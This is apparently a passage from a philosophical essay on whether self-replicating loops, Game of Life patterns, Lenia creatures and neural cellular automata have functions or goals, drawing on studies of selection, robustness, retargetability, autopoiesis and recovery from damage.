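Early studies treated all loops of the same size as one species, so evolution seemed to end once the smallest loops had taken over. Salzberg, Antony and Sayama (2004), in *Complex Genetic Evolution of Self-Replicating Loops*, recorded the sequence of signals in every loop at birth and found many more kinds. A size-4 loop has four growth signals, two turning signals and two spare core cells, and the spare cells can sit in different places. For a loop of size *n*, the number of sequences that can copy themselves exactly is the number of ways to choose *n* − 2 items from 2*n* − 2. That gives 15 for size 4, 3,003 for size 8 and over two billion for size 18.

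Salzberg and colleagues ran the fifteen size-4 kinds in competing pairs for 100,000 steps on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Some did much better than others, although they all take essentially the same time to copy themselves. In a run that started from a size-8 ancestor, the dominant size-4 sequence kept changing after the loops had stopped shrinking.

Some combinations of signals always survive the collisions that lead to new self-copying kinds. The researchers put a long one into a size-15 loop, which prevented its self-copying descendants from becoming any smaller. On a 401-by-401-cell grid, this population kept changing for over six million steps and then died out. It produced 7,106 kinds of loop, of which only 58 could copy themselves exactly.

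No finite grid can keep producing new forms for ever. A 200-by-200 grid of nine-state cells has 9⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so if it is deterministic it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. Selection can occur only during part of the grid's history, before the repetition begins, but a selected function requires only that selection took place.

### What a turning signal is for

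In a size-4 loop descended from much larger loops, a pair of 4s turns the arm left, and a loop without the pair can't copy itself. Loops with the pair produced descendants that inherited it, so on the selected-effect account, the pair's function is to turn the arm. The 4s also regularly take up room in the core, just as a heart regularly makes a thumping sound, but that isn't why loops with 4s produced descendants.

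A strict defender of the account might object that Sayama put the 4s into the ancestor, and that loops without them may never have competed with loops that had them. The position of the spare core cells is a better case, because Sayama didn't choose the winning arrangement, and Salzberg and colleagues recorded it displacing others.

The function of this arrangement is harder to determine. The sequences that survived best also tended to form denser colonies, which suggests that the function is to pack loops closely. However, the correlation was 0.67 at best and fell to 0.27 when the researchers measured colony growth over a longer period. Because the world is closed and deterministic, an experimenter could investigate further by editing the starting grid and running it again, which nobody can do with the evolutionary history of hearts.

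The same method produces an equivalent of Swampman. If someone starts a new run from a copy of the final grid, which is full of size-4 loops, the new loops behave exactly like the originals but have no ancestors. Their signals therefore have no selected functions yet.

### Are crystals selected too?

Copying at different rates may not seem enough to give something a purpose, since some crystals grow faster than others and nobody thinks a crystal's corners are *for* anything. Sayama and Nehaniv class the growth of crystals and snowflakes as trivial replication, together with rules that copy every pattern on the grid. Following von Neumann, they require that a self-reproducing thing be able to pass on a change. A crystal that grows quickly because it sits in a concentrated solution doesn't pass on this advantage. Langton's loop also fails the requirement, but the evoloop meets it.

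A hypothetical crystal could also meet this criterion. Suppose each new layer repeats the flaws of the layer below, and one flaw makes the crystal break easily into pieces that start new crystals. Crystals with the flaw would spread, and breaking the crystal would be the flaw's selected function. It seems better to accept this result than to treat it as a refutation of the account, because ascribing this function to the flaw explains why it is common without implying that anything benefits when the crystal breaks.

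Evoloops are in much the same position. Nothing inside a loop wears out, so its parts don't have to keep rebuilding one another as an animal's organs do. Sayama and Nehaniv list self-repair and self-maintenance among the things that no artificial self-reproducer has achieved. A lineage of loops could be said to maintain itself, since loops in a crowded grid keep dissolving and only copying preserves their kind, but the same could be said of the flawed crystals. The objection therefore doesn't rule out selected functions, but it does show that they can exist where nothing has interests.

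Someone has to define what counts as a loop, but the definition doesn't affect which patterns fill the grid. Salzberg's program, for example, detects a birth when a 6 appears in a certain arrangement of neighbouring cells, then follows the core round to check that the loop is closed. *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Evolutionary Systems* (2009) holds that the loops evolve only with respect to an observation process that supplies such a definition, which raises another worry, that the selection exists only in the description. But changes among size-4 loops were happening even when observers missed them by sorting loops only by size, and a finer description revealed them.

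### Copying without aiming to copy

Even if the 4s are for turning the arm, the loop itself need not have copying as a goal. An evoloop is certainly more robust than Langton's loop. In *Takeover of the arm caused by the collision of two evoloops* (Sayama, 1998), one loop takes over another's arm, a small variant forms between them, and all three can then go on reproducing. An evoloop leaves a working offspring under more sets of outside conditions than Langton's loop does, so in Braithwaite's terms that end has a larger variancy for the evoloop.

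However, nothing in the evoloop compares the unfinished offspring with a complete one. If a collision makes one side too short, no signal lengthens it again. Like the marble in the bowl, the loop is robust without correcting errors. The population also resembles the marble, since it reaches size 4 whether its ancestor was size 8 or 13, but nobody would say that it was *trying* to shrink. The second objection therefore succeeds. Selection gives the loop's parts functions, but the whole loop would need something more to have a goal, such as feedback.

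Sayama and Nehaniv mention a design from 2013 whose loops adapt their shapes to the space around them. This design comes closer to goal-directed behaviour, because the surroundings affect how a loop builds its copy as well as whether it succeeds.

### Two animats with the same score

Selection can also produce systems that respond to their surroundings from moment to moment. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, asks whether success at a task shows that a goal belongs to the system itself. An animat is a simulated creature. Each of hers was controlled by a small deterministic network of on-off elements, with up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements in between.

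The animats lived in a world 16 units wide and 36 high, with its left and right edges joined. Blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat could move one unit sideways at each update. It had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. A program scored the animats, favoured the more successful ones and altered their genes with pseudo-random numbers. Fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations each, and thirteen reached perfect scores.

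Albantakis compares two of the perfect animats. In one, signals travel only forwards, from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. In the other, two hidden elements also affect each other. Both networks solve the task, but she argues that only the second contains an entity with a boundary of its own. The first is a cascade of switches, and any boundary drawn around some of them would be arbitrary. She concludes that whether a goal is meaningful for a system itself depends on what the system *is*, which can't be determined from its fitness.

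Her argument relies on integrated information theory, which measures how much the parts of a system constrain one another. For example, if an element switches on only when both of its inputs were on, finding it on narrows the inputs' four possible earlier states to one. The theory measures such constraints on past and future states, and Φ is the amount that would be lost by dividing the system in the least damaging way. Φ is zero for a network whose connections run only forwards, because at least one part is unconstrained by the rest. It is above zero for the two hidden elements that affect each other.

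That equal fitness can come from different wiring needs no special theory, since the experiment shows it directly. The further conclusion requires two assumptions:

- A goal can be the system's own only if the system is a unified entity from its own point of view, whatever an observer sees in its behaviour.
- Φ correctly identifies such entities and their boundaries.

Someone who explains goals by feedback can reject the first assumption. The forward-only animat is still part of a feedback loop that runs through its world, because each movement changes where the next block appears to its sensors. A thermostat's feedback loop similarly runs through the room. On the selected-effect account, too, both networks have parts whose function is to catch small blocks, since selection favoured both networks for catching them.

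Her conclusion is more persuasive as a warning that a high score doesn't show that a system has a goal of its own. The experimenter chose what counted as success, and the animats would have evolved to avoid small blocks if she had reversed the rule. No one scored the evoloops, but they respond much less to their surroundings than the animats do. Albantakis doesn't claim that the integrated animat has goals either. Its two connected elements provide at most three mechanisms in her sense, and she thinks a system would need an enormous number to have goals of its own.

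Integration doesn't seem necessary for success at this task, since only six of the thirteen populations that performed perfectly evolved networks with feedback among their elements. In a harder version, with two sizes to catch and two to avoid, more integrated networks evolved. Albantakis suggests that integrated networks need fewer elements and connections to do the same work when resources are limited.

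Determinism doesn't prevent a system from being autonomous in her sense. Her measure gives equal weight to every possible state of the network, including states that a working animat never enters. Like robustness, it depends partly on what the system would do from different starting states. Even if the two animats behaved identically throughout their lives, they would still differ in Φ because of what their wiring would have done from other states.

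## Blocks, gliders and eaters: robustness in the Game of Life

An evoloop can keep copying itself after a collision even though nothing in it corrects errors, so its robustness doesn't amount to a goal. Researchers can study robustness more closely in Conway's Game of Life, where many patterns are small enough to work through by hand and it is possible to try every disturbance of a given kind.

### Three patterns, step by step

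The block is a square of four live cells. Each has three live neighbours, so all four survive. No dead cell next to the square has more than two live neighbours, so none becomes live. The block therefore never changes, and players of Life call such a pattern a still life.

The glider has five live cells. In this diagram O is a live cell and a dot is a dead one:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
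. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

After four steps the glider has its original shape again, one cell further down and one further to the right. It moves across a grid of fixed cells because at every step two live cells die and two dead cells become live. No cell stays live for more than four steps.

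The eater is a still life of seven cells, shaped like a fishhook. Here a glider runs into its corner:

```
start       step 1      step 2      step 3      step 4
..O.....    .O......    ..O.....    ........    ........
O.O.....    ..OO....    ...O....    ..O.....    ........
.OO.....    .OOO....    .O......    ........    ........
....OO..    ...OOO..    .....O..    ....OO..    ....OO..
....O.O.    ....O.O.    ...OO.O.    ....O.O.    ....O.O.
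......O.    ......O.    ......O.    ......O.    ......O.
......OO    ......OO    ......OO    ......OO    ......OO
```

At step 2 the glider has broken up and the eater has lost its corner cell. At step 3 the corner cell is back, and at step 4 the last of the glider is gone.

The collision helps repair the eater. The empty corner has two live neighbours in the eater, but a dead cell needs exactly three to become live. The third is a stray cell left by the collision, diagonally below the gap. If someone deletes only the corner cell of an eater on an otherwise empty grid, there is no third neighbour, and the whole pattern dies out in six steps.

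### Flint's optimising systems

In an essay called *The Ground of Optimization*, Alex Flint defined an optimising system as one that evolves from a broad basin of attraction towards a small set of target configurations, despite perturbations. Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, gave two of his measures, robustness and retargetability, exact definitions in Life. They were interested in agency as a source of risk from AI, but they chose Life because it is deterministic and has no ready-made boundary between an agent and its environment. They matched Flint's everyday examples with patterns:

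| Pattern in Life | Flint's everyday example | Does it optimise? |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A bottle cap | No |
| Glider | A satellite in orbit | No |
| Eater | A ball in a valley | Yes |
| Mobile eater (hypothetical) | The same ball, with a robot to help it | Yes |

The block stays in place but is easy to destroy. A collision can redirect a glider, but the glider doesn't return to its old path, just as a satellite doesn't return to its orbit after a knock. The eater ends up alone on the grid from a variety of starting states. The mobile eater, which nobody has built, would travel around looking for patterns to consume. (Flint has also asked whether a pattern could take control of a large region of the grid.)

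The ball in a valley is equivalent to the earlier example of the marble in a bowl. Flint's definition of optimising includes it, so anyone who denies that the marble has a goal should also deny that optimising, in his sense, is enough for having a goal.

Krakovna and Kumar start from the fact that agent and environment consist of the same cells. The agent *p* is a pattern with finitely many live cells, and the context *c* is a pattern that fills the rest of the grid. A mask covers the agent's live cells and a border one cell wide around them. The combined starting state *c*(*p*) matches *p* inside the mask and *c* everywhere else. The target *P* is a set of states of the whole grid. With *C* as a set of contexts, the definition is:

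*p* is robust for *P* within *C* if, for every *c* in *C*, the run that starts from *c*(*p*) reaches a state in *P*

For the eater, *C* contains grids with only the eater and gliders heading towards it, and *P* contains only the grid with the eater alone. A commenter pointed out that this *C* is too broad, because the gliders have to travel along one particular diagonal. Another mentioned a larger pattern, eater 2, that can absorb gliders on four neighbouring diagonals.

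The definition is easy to satisfy if *P* is large. Any pattern is robust for the set of all grids that contain it at the start, since it reaches that target before the first step. So Krakovna and Kumar also consider the smallest target for which a pattern is robust within given contexts. If the contexts are other still lifes that don't touch a block, nothing moves, so the smallest target must contain a different grid for each context. With the gliders as contexts, the eater's smallest target is a single grid. A pattern looks more like an optimising system as *C* grows and *P* shrinks, but Krakovna and Kumar left open how to measure the size of either.

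### The empty board and the choice of disturbances

At first Krakovna and Kumar counted the empty board as an optimising system too. A lone live cell dies at the next step, and so does a pair, so many sparsely filled grids end up empty. Then they noticed that every finite pattern would count as an optimising system by the same test. If a few stray cells start far from a block, for instance, they die and leave only the block. They withdrew the empty board as an example because this result was uninteresting.

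One commenter accepted it. He imagined a universe in which two planets twenty light years from Earth are about to collide. From a wide range of starting states, that universe reaches a state in which the planets have crashed, whatever people on Earth do in the meantime. He suggested treating the planets and the Earth as independent systems, since neither affects the other before the crash.

One possible repair is to run each context again with the pattern removed. The stray cells die whether or not the block is there, but the glider would have kept moving forever if the eater had not been in its way. If robustness counts only contexts where the pattern affects the outcome, the empty board no longer qualifies as robust, but the eater still does.

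The repair doesn't settle which disturbances should count, and the ranking of the block and the eater depends on that. If any one cell of a block is deleted, the gap has three live neighbours, so the cell comes back at the next step. The block is therefore more robust than the eater against deletions of one cell, since the eater doesn't survive the loss of its corner.

A block regrows a single deleted cell, but an added cell can change it permanently. A live cell at any of its four outer corners turns it into a boat, a still life of five cells. *Conway's game "Life" perturbed* (Vidunas and Vaicekauskas, 2025) counts 28 dead cells near a block that transform or destroy it if made live. Twelve of them touch the block, and the other sixteen are one cell further out. Krakovna and Kumar's mask covers the block and the twelve cells that touch it, so their contexts can include the sixteen further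 out but can't include a deletion. Their verdict therefore doesn't take into account the block's one ability to repair itself. Yet players of Life knew the block as an eater before they found the fishhook, because it can absorb a beehive, a six-cell still life that a pattern called the queen bee leaves behind.

In a larger survey, *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) disturbed many patterns and also found that recovery is rare. According to a summary of the paper, they added or removed one or two live cells, and no still life was the most resilient to more than one kind of change. A commenter on Krakovna and Kumar's post described it as an open problem whether any pattern in Life recovers from a change to any single cell.

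A pattern can also be extremely robust without seeming to pursue a goal. *Computation with competing patterns in Life-like automaton* (2011) describes a variant of Life in which a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly two live neighbours, and a live cell survives if it has two to five. A six-by-six still life in this variant survives every disturbance, including collisions with gliders. It resembles the zeros in Ashby's ring of digits, which persist without having to do anything.

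We can therefore reasonably call the eater robust against certain gliders, but a claim about robustness is incomplete unless it specifies the disturbances. This is the problem of choosing Nagel's range *K* again. In Life, we can at least base the range on what moves about the grid. Gliders are common there, whereas nothing in the rule deletes a single cell and leaves its neighbours alone. That gives some reason to prefer Krakovna and Kumar's ranking, but it doesn't give the eater a goal, since no part of the eater responds to the difference between its damaged and intact shapes.

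A commenter sketched a pattern that would come closer to goal-directed behaviour. Whenever a glider hit the wall around it, the wall would collapse in a predictable way, and the collapse would trigger machinery inside to build a new one. The pattern would have a separate part for repair, much as the body has kidneys to regulate the blood.

### Changing the target

Turning a thermostat's dial gives the same device a different goal. Krakovna and Kumar define retargetability to capture this. A pattern *p* is retargetable for a set of possible targets if there is some set of contexts *C* such that, for each target in the set, a small change to *p* produces a pattern that is robust for that target within *C*.

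One of their examples is a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. Rotating it sends the gliders into a different quarter of the grid. Another is a pattern that works as a Turing machine, where changing the input on the tape changes the result it computes. They again leave "small" undefined. Rotating a gun is a small change in that it takes few words to describe, but it alters many cells. Changing a short input is small by either measure.

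They suspect that robustness and retargetability are in tension. If a small change to the input can redirect the machine, a stray glider that makes that change will redirect it too. A thermostat avoids this problem because draughts can't turn its dial, so the tension may depend on whether the disturbances a system usually meets can change the part that sets its target.

Retargetability seems to be evidence of a goal rather than a requirement for one. If changing one setting changes the end while the rest of the device stays the same, it is natural to say that the setting represents the end. But Nagel's standard example of a goal was the regulation of blood, and nobody can easily reset the 90% water level in a mammal's blood. A gun that someone can rotate is retargetable, but it doesn't steer towards anything because it doesn't adjust its own aim.

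### Sixteen million surroundings for a glider

Krakovna and Kumar dismiss the glider in a sentence. Randall Beer, who works on cognitive science and artificial life, examined it exhaustively in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014). He counts both the five live cells and the dead cells in their neighbourhoods as part of the glider, since it keeps its form only if those cells are dead. The 24 cells surrounding this enlarged glider can each be live or dead, which gives 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible surroundings.

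A glider alternates between two basic shapes, which Beer calls the wedge and the rocket. Each can point in four directions and has a mirror image, so there are sixteen glider states. Beer put every one of the surroundings around one wedge and one rocket, on an otherwise empty grid, and applied the rule once. Symmetry gave him the results for the other fourteen states. The surroundings destroy the wedge in 99.57% of cases and the rocket in 99.87%. The rest fall into six classes according to the glider state that follows. Two of the six reverse the wedge's direction, and the table combines them:

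| Shape | What happens to the glider | Number of surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | Continues as on an empty grid | 8,320 |
| Wedge | Keeps its direction but becomes a wedge again, not a rocket | 21,112 |
| Wedge | Reverses its direction | 43,008 |
| Rocket | Continues as on an empty grid | 15,456 |
| Rocket | Turns onto the other diagonal | 7,040 |

Beer could also explain why each class has its particular members. For example, a certain new glider may form only if a particular dead cell stays dead. If that cell already has three live neighbours inside the old glider, a fourth neighbour, in the surroundings, must also be live to keep it from becoming live. Conditions like this one, for every cell of the new glider, determine the whole class.

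In these experiments the surroundings last for one step, but Beer then let them evolve by the Game of Life's rule. Of the 72,440 surroundings that a wedge survives for one step, it survives 4,458 for two steps, 2,362 for five and 2,241 for more than ten.

Beer calls the set of interactions a glider can undergo without ceasing to be a glider its *cognitive domain*. The term comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, for whom a living thing "knows" a feature of its surroundings only if the feature changes it without destroying it. In this sense the glider distinguishes only six classes of surroundings. Beer admits that the word "cognitive" is controversial and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral. The neutral term seems better, because by the same standard a car dented by a lamp post would "know" the lamp post.

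The figures support Krakovna and Kumar's conclusion. A wedge that survives its surroundings usually leaves on a different course, and nothing returns it to its original one. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas studied the nine most common patterns in Life, including the glider, and found that flipping a single cell never turns any of the other eight into a glider. If being a glider is a target, small changes rarely bring other patterns to it.

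### Does a glider maintain itself?

Maturana and Varela called living things *autopoietic*, or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components whose interactions keep the network going. Their standard example is a cell, whose molecules take part in reactions that make more of those molecules and hold them together.

*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) describes a glider as a network of processes. Each process is an application of Life's rule to one cell and its neighbours, which makes the cell live, kills it or leaves it as it was. The result affects which processes can happen next. The network has 352 processes and 5,912 links between them. Apart from 32 that deal with cells the glider leaves behind, the processes form a closed network in which each depends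 on others and others depend on it, similar to the way the heart and the other organs sustain each other. The glider's constant turnover of live cells also makes it more like an organism than an evoloop, in which nothing wears out.

One objection is that the same description fits things that plainly don't live or strive, such as the block, whose four cells keep one another alive at every step. In an exchange about autopoiesis in The Observer, Conor Doherty accepted that the block's organisation is closed but denied that it is autopoietic, because it has nothing like a metabolism and is "More like a rock". Turney (2021), in *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life*, counts still lifes, oscillators and moving patterns as autopoietic. If Turney is right, autopoiesis in Life means little more than persistence. Requiring a metabolism, as Doherty does, keeps more of the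 original idea, and the glider comes closer to meeting that requirement than the block does.

The glider's boundary also depends on a decision by the observer. Beer and colleagues say that a glider has perished as soon as anything disrupts its organisation, but they point out that one could instead let it survive if it re-forms immediately, which would change the limits of what it can withstand. Under the strict standard, the eater would count as having perished, because it briefly stops being an eater. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, notes that Beer gives no general criterion for which structures count as entities, and that it becomes unclear what counts as the same entity when patterns collide, appear or vanish. The counts of surroundings are still not subjective, because once someone has fixed what counts as a glider, the rule determines which surroundings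 destroy it.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo raises an objection that is more serious for goals. He argues that self-production alone gives only two values, survival and disintegration. An organism can also do better or worse, and it regulates itself to stay away from its limits. He calls this self-regulation *adaptivity* and thinks it has to be added to autopoiesis.

Beer replies that the glider already makes finer distinctions. The surroundings it survives put it into different states, which differ in what they can survive next. In its wedge state, it can withstand more than three times as many surroundings as in its rocket state. He concludes that dynamics alone may be enough for adaptivity.

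The glider is a poor example of this, though it may be true of richer systems. An undisturbed wedge always becomes a rocket at the next step, however dangerous its surroundings, and nothing in the glider favours the safer shape. Beer and colleagues report that the glider can't sense the ring of cells beyond its immediate surroundings, although those cells help to determine how close it is to destruction. They add that a system can be adaptive without sensing its limits directly if it can sense something correlated with them, but the glider doesn't use any such sign to steer away from danger. It has a thin kind of self-production, in which its form at one step is the reason for its form at the next, but it doesn't regulate that production. Beer also describes some surroundings as "good" and others as "bad" for the glider, which requires an argument that a glider has interests. Bedau's theory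 needed a theory of value at the same point.

### The eater in a closed world

An eater alone on a grid stays the same at every step, so its robustness shows only when another pattern reaches it. That pattern was on the grid from the start, and the same rule that keeps the eater unchanged moved the pattern towards it. The disturbance comes from outside the eater but from within the grid. Damage and recovery can therefore both occur in a closed deterministic world, as in the sealed homeostat, but here no part of the world is a device for causing disturbances.

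Krakovna and Kumar call such collisions embedded perturbations. A commenter suggested that these could stand in for all other perturbations, since one can always enlarge the system until it includes the experimenter. The reply was that some outside disturbances probably have no embedded equivalent. This is correct if the enlarged system must still be a Life grid. In *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, Salo and Törmä (2022) prove that for every number *n* there is a state that can be traced back *n* steps but no further. With *n* = 0, the state has no predecessor. A collision therefore cannot produce it, although someone at a keyboard can create it in the middle of a run.

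Beer's study shows that a glider's range of behaviour can be much narrower without outside intervention. An experimenter who replaces the surroundings at every step can bring a glider from any of its sixteen states to any other in at most four steps. But when Beer started a wedge in every possible immediate surrounding and then applied only Life's own rule, the gliders that lasted beyond the second step flew on. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) went on to study whole Life universes small enough to chart every state. This let him derive every possible life of a glider from the ways it and its environment constrain each other, and locate each one in a map that contains only the universe's own states.

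Outside disturbances are still useful for measuring what a pattern can withstand. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas add chance to Life by letting cells flip at random, very rarely. They suggest that a model with chance suits living processes better than deterministic laws do, because resilience matters more to life than the particular laws underneath. But in their model chance only selects which cell flips. Conway's rule determines what a block does after the flip, and the figure of 28 follows from that rule too. A pattern's resilience therefore depends on this deterministic rule, even if no random flip ever occurs.

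Krakovna and Kumar's definition compares the histories that follow from different starting states, one for each context. A lone eater is therefore robust even if no glider ever comes, just as the thermostat in the warm room was. The eater can reach the same end from different starts only if the rule also merges histories. Once the glider has gone, the grid is identical to one on which the eater had always been alone. By contrast, Salo and Törmä found a still life containing a part whose only possible predecessor is that same part, so every history that includes the still life has included that part from the beginning. Like state 4 of the four-state map, that part is stable, but no history that starts without it can reach it.

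The lone eater also makes the Humean objection sharper. A grid that only ever contains an eater exhibits just seven of the rule's eighteen cases. No dead cell on it ever has exactly three live neighbours, so nothing is ever born. Its whole history fits equally well with a rule under which dead cells always stay dead, which would make gliders impossible. If laws only summarise what happens, there is no fact on that grid about what the eater would do to a glider. A glider elsewhere on the grid, even one flying away from the eater, would add births to the history that the laws summarise.

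## Patterns that recover from damage: Lenia, grown images and sorting lists

An eater in the Game of Life can absorb a glider even if none has reached it before. Animals heal partly because their ancestors survived injuries and passed on the ability to heal. Does a system need to have encountered disturbances in the past to withstand them now?

The claim that exposure to disturbances helps make a system robust is about causes. It is easily confused with a claim about what goals are, namely that a system has no goal unless disturbances have tested it. Researchers can test the causal claim by producing some patterns with exposure to damage and others without it, then damaging them all. The results also bear on the claim about goals, because some patterns withstand disturbances they had never been exposed to.

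### The Lenia rule

Cells in Life are either live or dead. In Lenia, a cellular automaton that Bert Chan introduced in 2019, every cell has a value between 0 and 1 and changes by a small amount at each step. The grid's opposite edges join, and every cell follows the same rule:

1. Take a weighted average of the values in a disc around the cell. The weights, *K*, depend only on distance and add up to 1.
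2. Apply a fixed function *G*, which turns this average into a rate of growth or decay.
3. Add a small fraction Δ*t* of that rate to the cell's value, and cut the result off at 0 and 1.

With *A* for the values on the grid and \* for the averaging, this gives:

*A*ₜ₊₁ = clip( *A*ₜ + Δ*t* · *G*(*K* \* *A*ₜ) )

If a cell has the value 0.6 and Δ*t* is 0.1, it rises to 0.65 when *G* gives 0.5 and falls to 0.5 when *G* gives −1. Nothing in the rule is random, so Lenia is deterministic. For some choices of *K* and *G*, compact patterns form that travel across the grid and keep their shape, much as gliders do in Life. Researchers call these patterns creatures.

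### Creatures that turn away from what they can't register

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, hid regions of the grid from the update rule. With *B* = 1 for hidden cells and 0 for visible ones, the average in the first step becomes:

*K* \* (*A*(1 − *B*)) / *K* \* (1 − *B*)

The average leaves out hidden cells, whereas it counts empty cells as zeros. If a third of the weight around a cell falls on hidden cells, the formula multiplies the contribution of the others by 1.5 to compensate. The hidden regions are there from the first step, so if we treat the map of them as part of the grid's state, each run is a closed deterministic system and the disturbance is internal.

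The researchers took four creatures from Chan's catalogue, with the code names O2u, K4s, K6s and S1s. They placed each one at the centre of ten different layouts of hidden regions, facing each of 360 directions, and ran it for up to 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from the hidden regions:

- O2u travels straight until the discs around its cells begin to overlap a hidden region. If the region is to its front right, it turns left, and it turns more strongly as it gets closer. It copes better with regions that it meets at an angle than with those it meets head-on.
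- K4s often follows the edge of a region and leaves in a new direction at the end. Sometimes it changes into a pulsating shape, then re-forms and travels back the way it came.
- K6s often travels along edges without turning away at once, and it survives long periods with much of its surroundings hidden.
- S1s died when it met hidden regions.

Cool and colleagues named this avoidance "agnosiophobia", fear of the unknown, though their explanation does not involve fear. To find the mechanism, they permanently hid a three-by-three patch of cells at each position on each creature's body in turn. A patch on the right flank generally made the creature turn left, and a patch on the left made it turn right. The positions that caused the largest turns were next to those that killed the creature. Large turns came only after the creature had spent a long time badly out of shape, although many long recoveries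 changed its heading very little.

Lenia's rule treats all directions alike, so a creature facing north is as stable as the same creature facing east. After a disturbance within its basin of attraction, the rule restores the creature's shape but not its heading. Different disturbances therefore lead back to the same shape but to different headings, which Cool and colleagues call *partial equifinality*. A small disturbance deep inside the basin leaves the heading almost unchanged, but one that carries the creature close to the basin's edge, where it nearly dies, can leave it facing another way. S1s also has a free heading, but most of its front edge is lethal, so a region ahead usually kills it before it can turn.

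This explains why creatures turn, but not why they turn *away*. Cool and colleagues point out that the turn could have gone the other way. A creature that turned right when its right flank was damaged would restore its shape in the same way, but it would steer into the danger. Nobody designed O2u to avoid hidden regions, and no selection favoured the ability. O2u therefore resembles the missile that came together by accident.

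If luck in a system's origin doesn't matter, there is a stronger case that O2u has a goal than there is for any of the patterns in Life considered so far. Beer's glider did not respond to danger beyond its immediate surroundings, whereas O2u starts to turn before the hidden region covers any part of its body. The turn is negative feedback because it reduces the overlap that caused it. However, the same cells make up O2u's body, detect the overlap and change its course, so it has no separate part that regulates it in the way kidneys regulate a mammal's blood.

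### Energy or the shape of the basin

Heylighen requires a goal to be an attractor far from thermodynamic equilibrium, to exclude the marble in a bowl. Cool and colleagues object that this also excludes Lenia, since its rule has no quantity corresponding to energy. The requirement risks excluding any system with an unusual or hidden relation to energy, however rich its behaviour. They suggest instead ranking people, Lenia creatures and the marble on one scale, using features of their attractors and basins, such as how many things can vary while the system stays in its attractor, and how disturbances change the attractors and basins.

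Their objection to an energy requirement is reasonable, because whether something steers towards an end doesn't seem to depend on how it gets its power. But their two conditions for avoidance, a free variable and disturbances that shift it, are easy to meet. The marble would meet them in a ring-shaped gutter instead of a bowl. If a finger pushes it up the side at a slant, it rolls back to the bottom further round the ring, out of the finger's reach. The marble has recovered its height, its position round the ring was free to change, and it has moved away from what disturbed it. Anyone who grants O2u a goal but denies the marble one needs some further difference between them. Cool and colleagues don't claim to have a complete measure, and they leave open whether the shape of a basin is enough to ground one.

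### Searching for creatures with obstacles in the way

Many of Chan's creatures are fragile, and people found them largely by hand. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) automated the search and gave Lenia a second layer containing fixed obstacles that block a creature's growth. Their program adjusted the rule and the starting pattern so that a compact pattern would reach a chosen place within 50 steps. It chose nearby places at first and more distant ones later, until the pattern had to cross an area where the obstacles changed position between attempts. The target place is a goal of the search, not of the creature, because the finished rule is the same everywhere on the grid and can't specify one location.

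Ten searches produced 1,600 combinations of rule and starting pattern. Of these, 486 gave moving creatures, and 261 of those survived more than 95% of the tests with obstacles. For comparison, the researchers tried 117,000 random combinations, which took the same amount of computing. Only 30 gave moving creatures, but 20 of those reached the same survival rate.

These results support the causal claim. When Hamon and colleagues removed the obstacles from the search, robustness no longer rose as it had with obstacles present, so the longer distances alone don't explain the improvement. The creatures from the full search also survived disturbances that the search had never included, such as random gaps in cell updates, changes of scale and up to 48 obstacles at once. Fast-moving obstacles still killed many of them, though fewer than among the creatures found at random or by hand.

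Yet the 20 robust creatures from the random trials had never met an obstacle in any search, so meeting obstacles isn't *necessary* for surviving them. Two thirds of the moving creatures from the random trials passed, compared with just over half of those from the search. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the random trials produced only 30 moving creatures, and the search's 486 include some from its early stages, before any obstacles. The search mainly provided many more robust creatures, and faster ones.

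### Images that grow back

Researchers can also train automata to produce a particular shape. In *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) introduced automata that grow a picture, such as a lizard, from a single cell. Each cell holds sixteen numbers, four for its visible colour and transparency and twelve hidden ones. Every cell uses the same small neural network, with about 8,000 adjustable parameters, to calculate how it changes based on its own numbers and those of its eight neighbours. After a run, a program compares the result with the target picture and adjusts the parameters to make the next result closer.

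In the first experiment, every training run started from the single cell. The trained rules grew the right picture, but when the researchers let them keep running, some pictures died out and others kept growing. In the next experiment, some training runs started from the results of earlier ones. This encouraged the picture to become an attractor, and it then remained stable. The researchers then cut away half of a grown picture or a square from its middle. Some rules reacted badly, but the lizard regrew well even though its training had included no deliberate damage.

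To make regrowth more reliable, Mordvintsev and colleagues erased random circles from some of the starting pictures during training, which they described as enlarging the basin of attraction. The resulting rules repaired damage much better, including rectangular cuts that were absent from training.

The lizard is weaker evidence than it first appears that past disturbance is unnecessary. Early in training, the rule often had to start from incomplete or malformed lizards left by earlier runs and improve them. Although training included no clean cuts, a lizard with a part missing is the same state whether a cut or a failed run produced it.

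*Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that a rule that produces a single texture also repairs it after this kind of training, even if the training included no damage. A rule that can produce several textures tends to fill the hole with patches of the wrong ones unless its training includes damage. When a system has more than one attractor, a disturbance can push part of it towards a different one.

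### Removing the randomness

These first grown images weren't strictly deterministic. At each step every cell had a one in two chance of skipping its update, because Mordvintsev and colleagues didn't want the cells to depend on a shared clock. In Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025), the computer scientist Sebastian Risi says this unpredictability is partly why the automata can regenerate, since it forces them to develop ways of coping.

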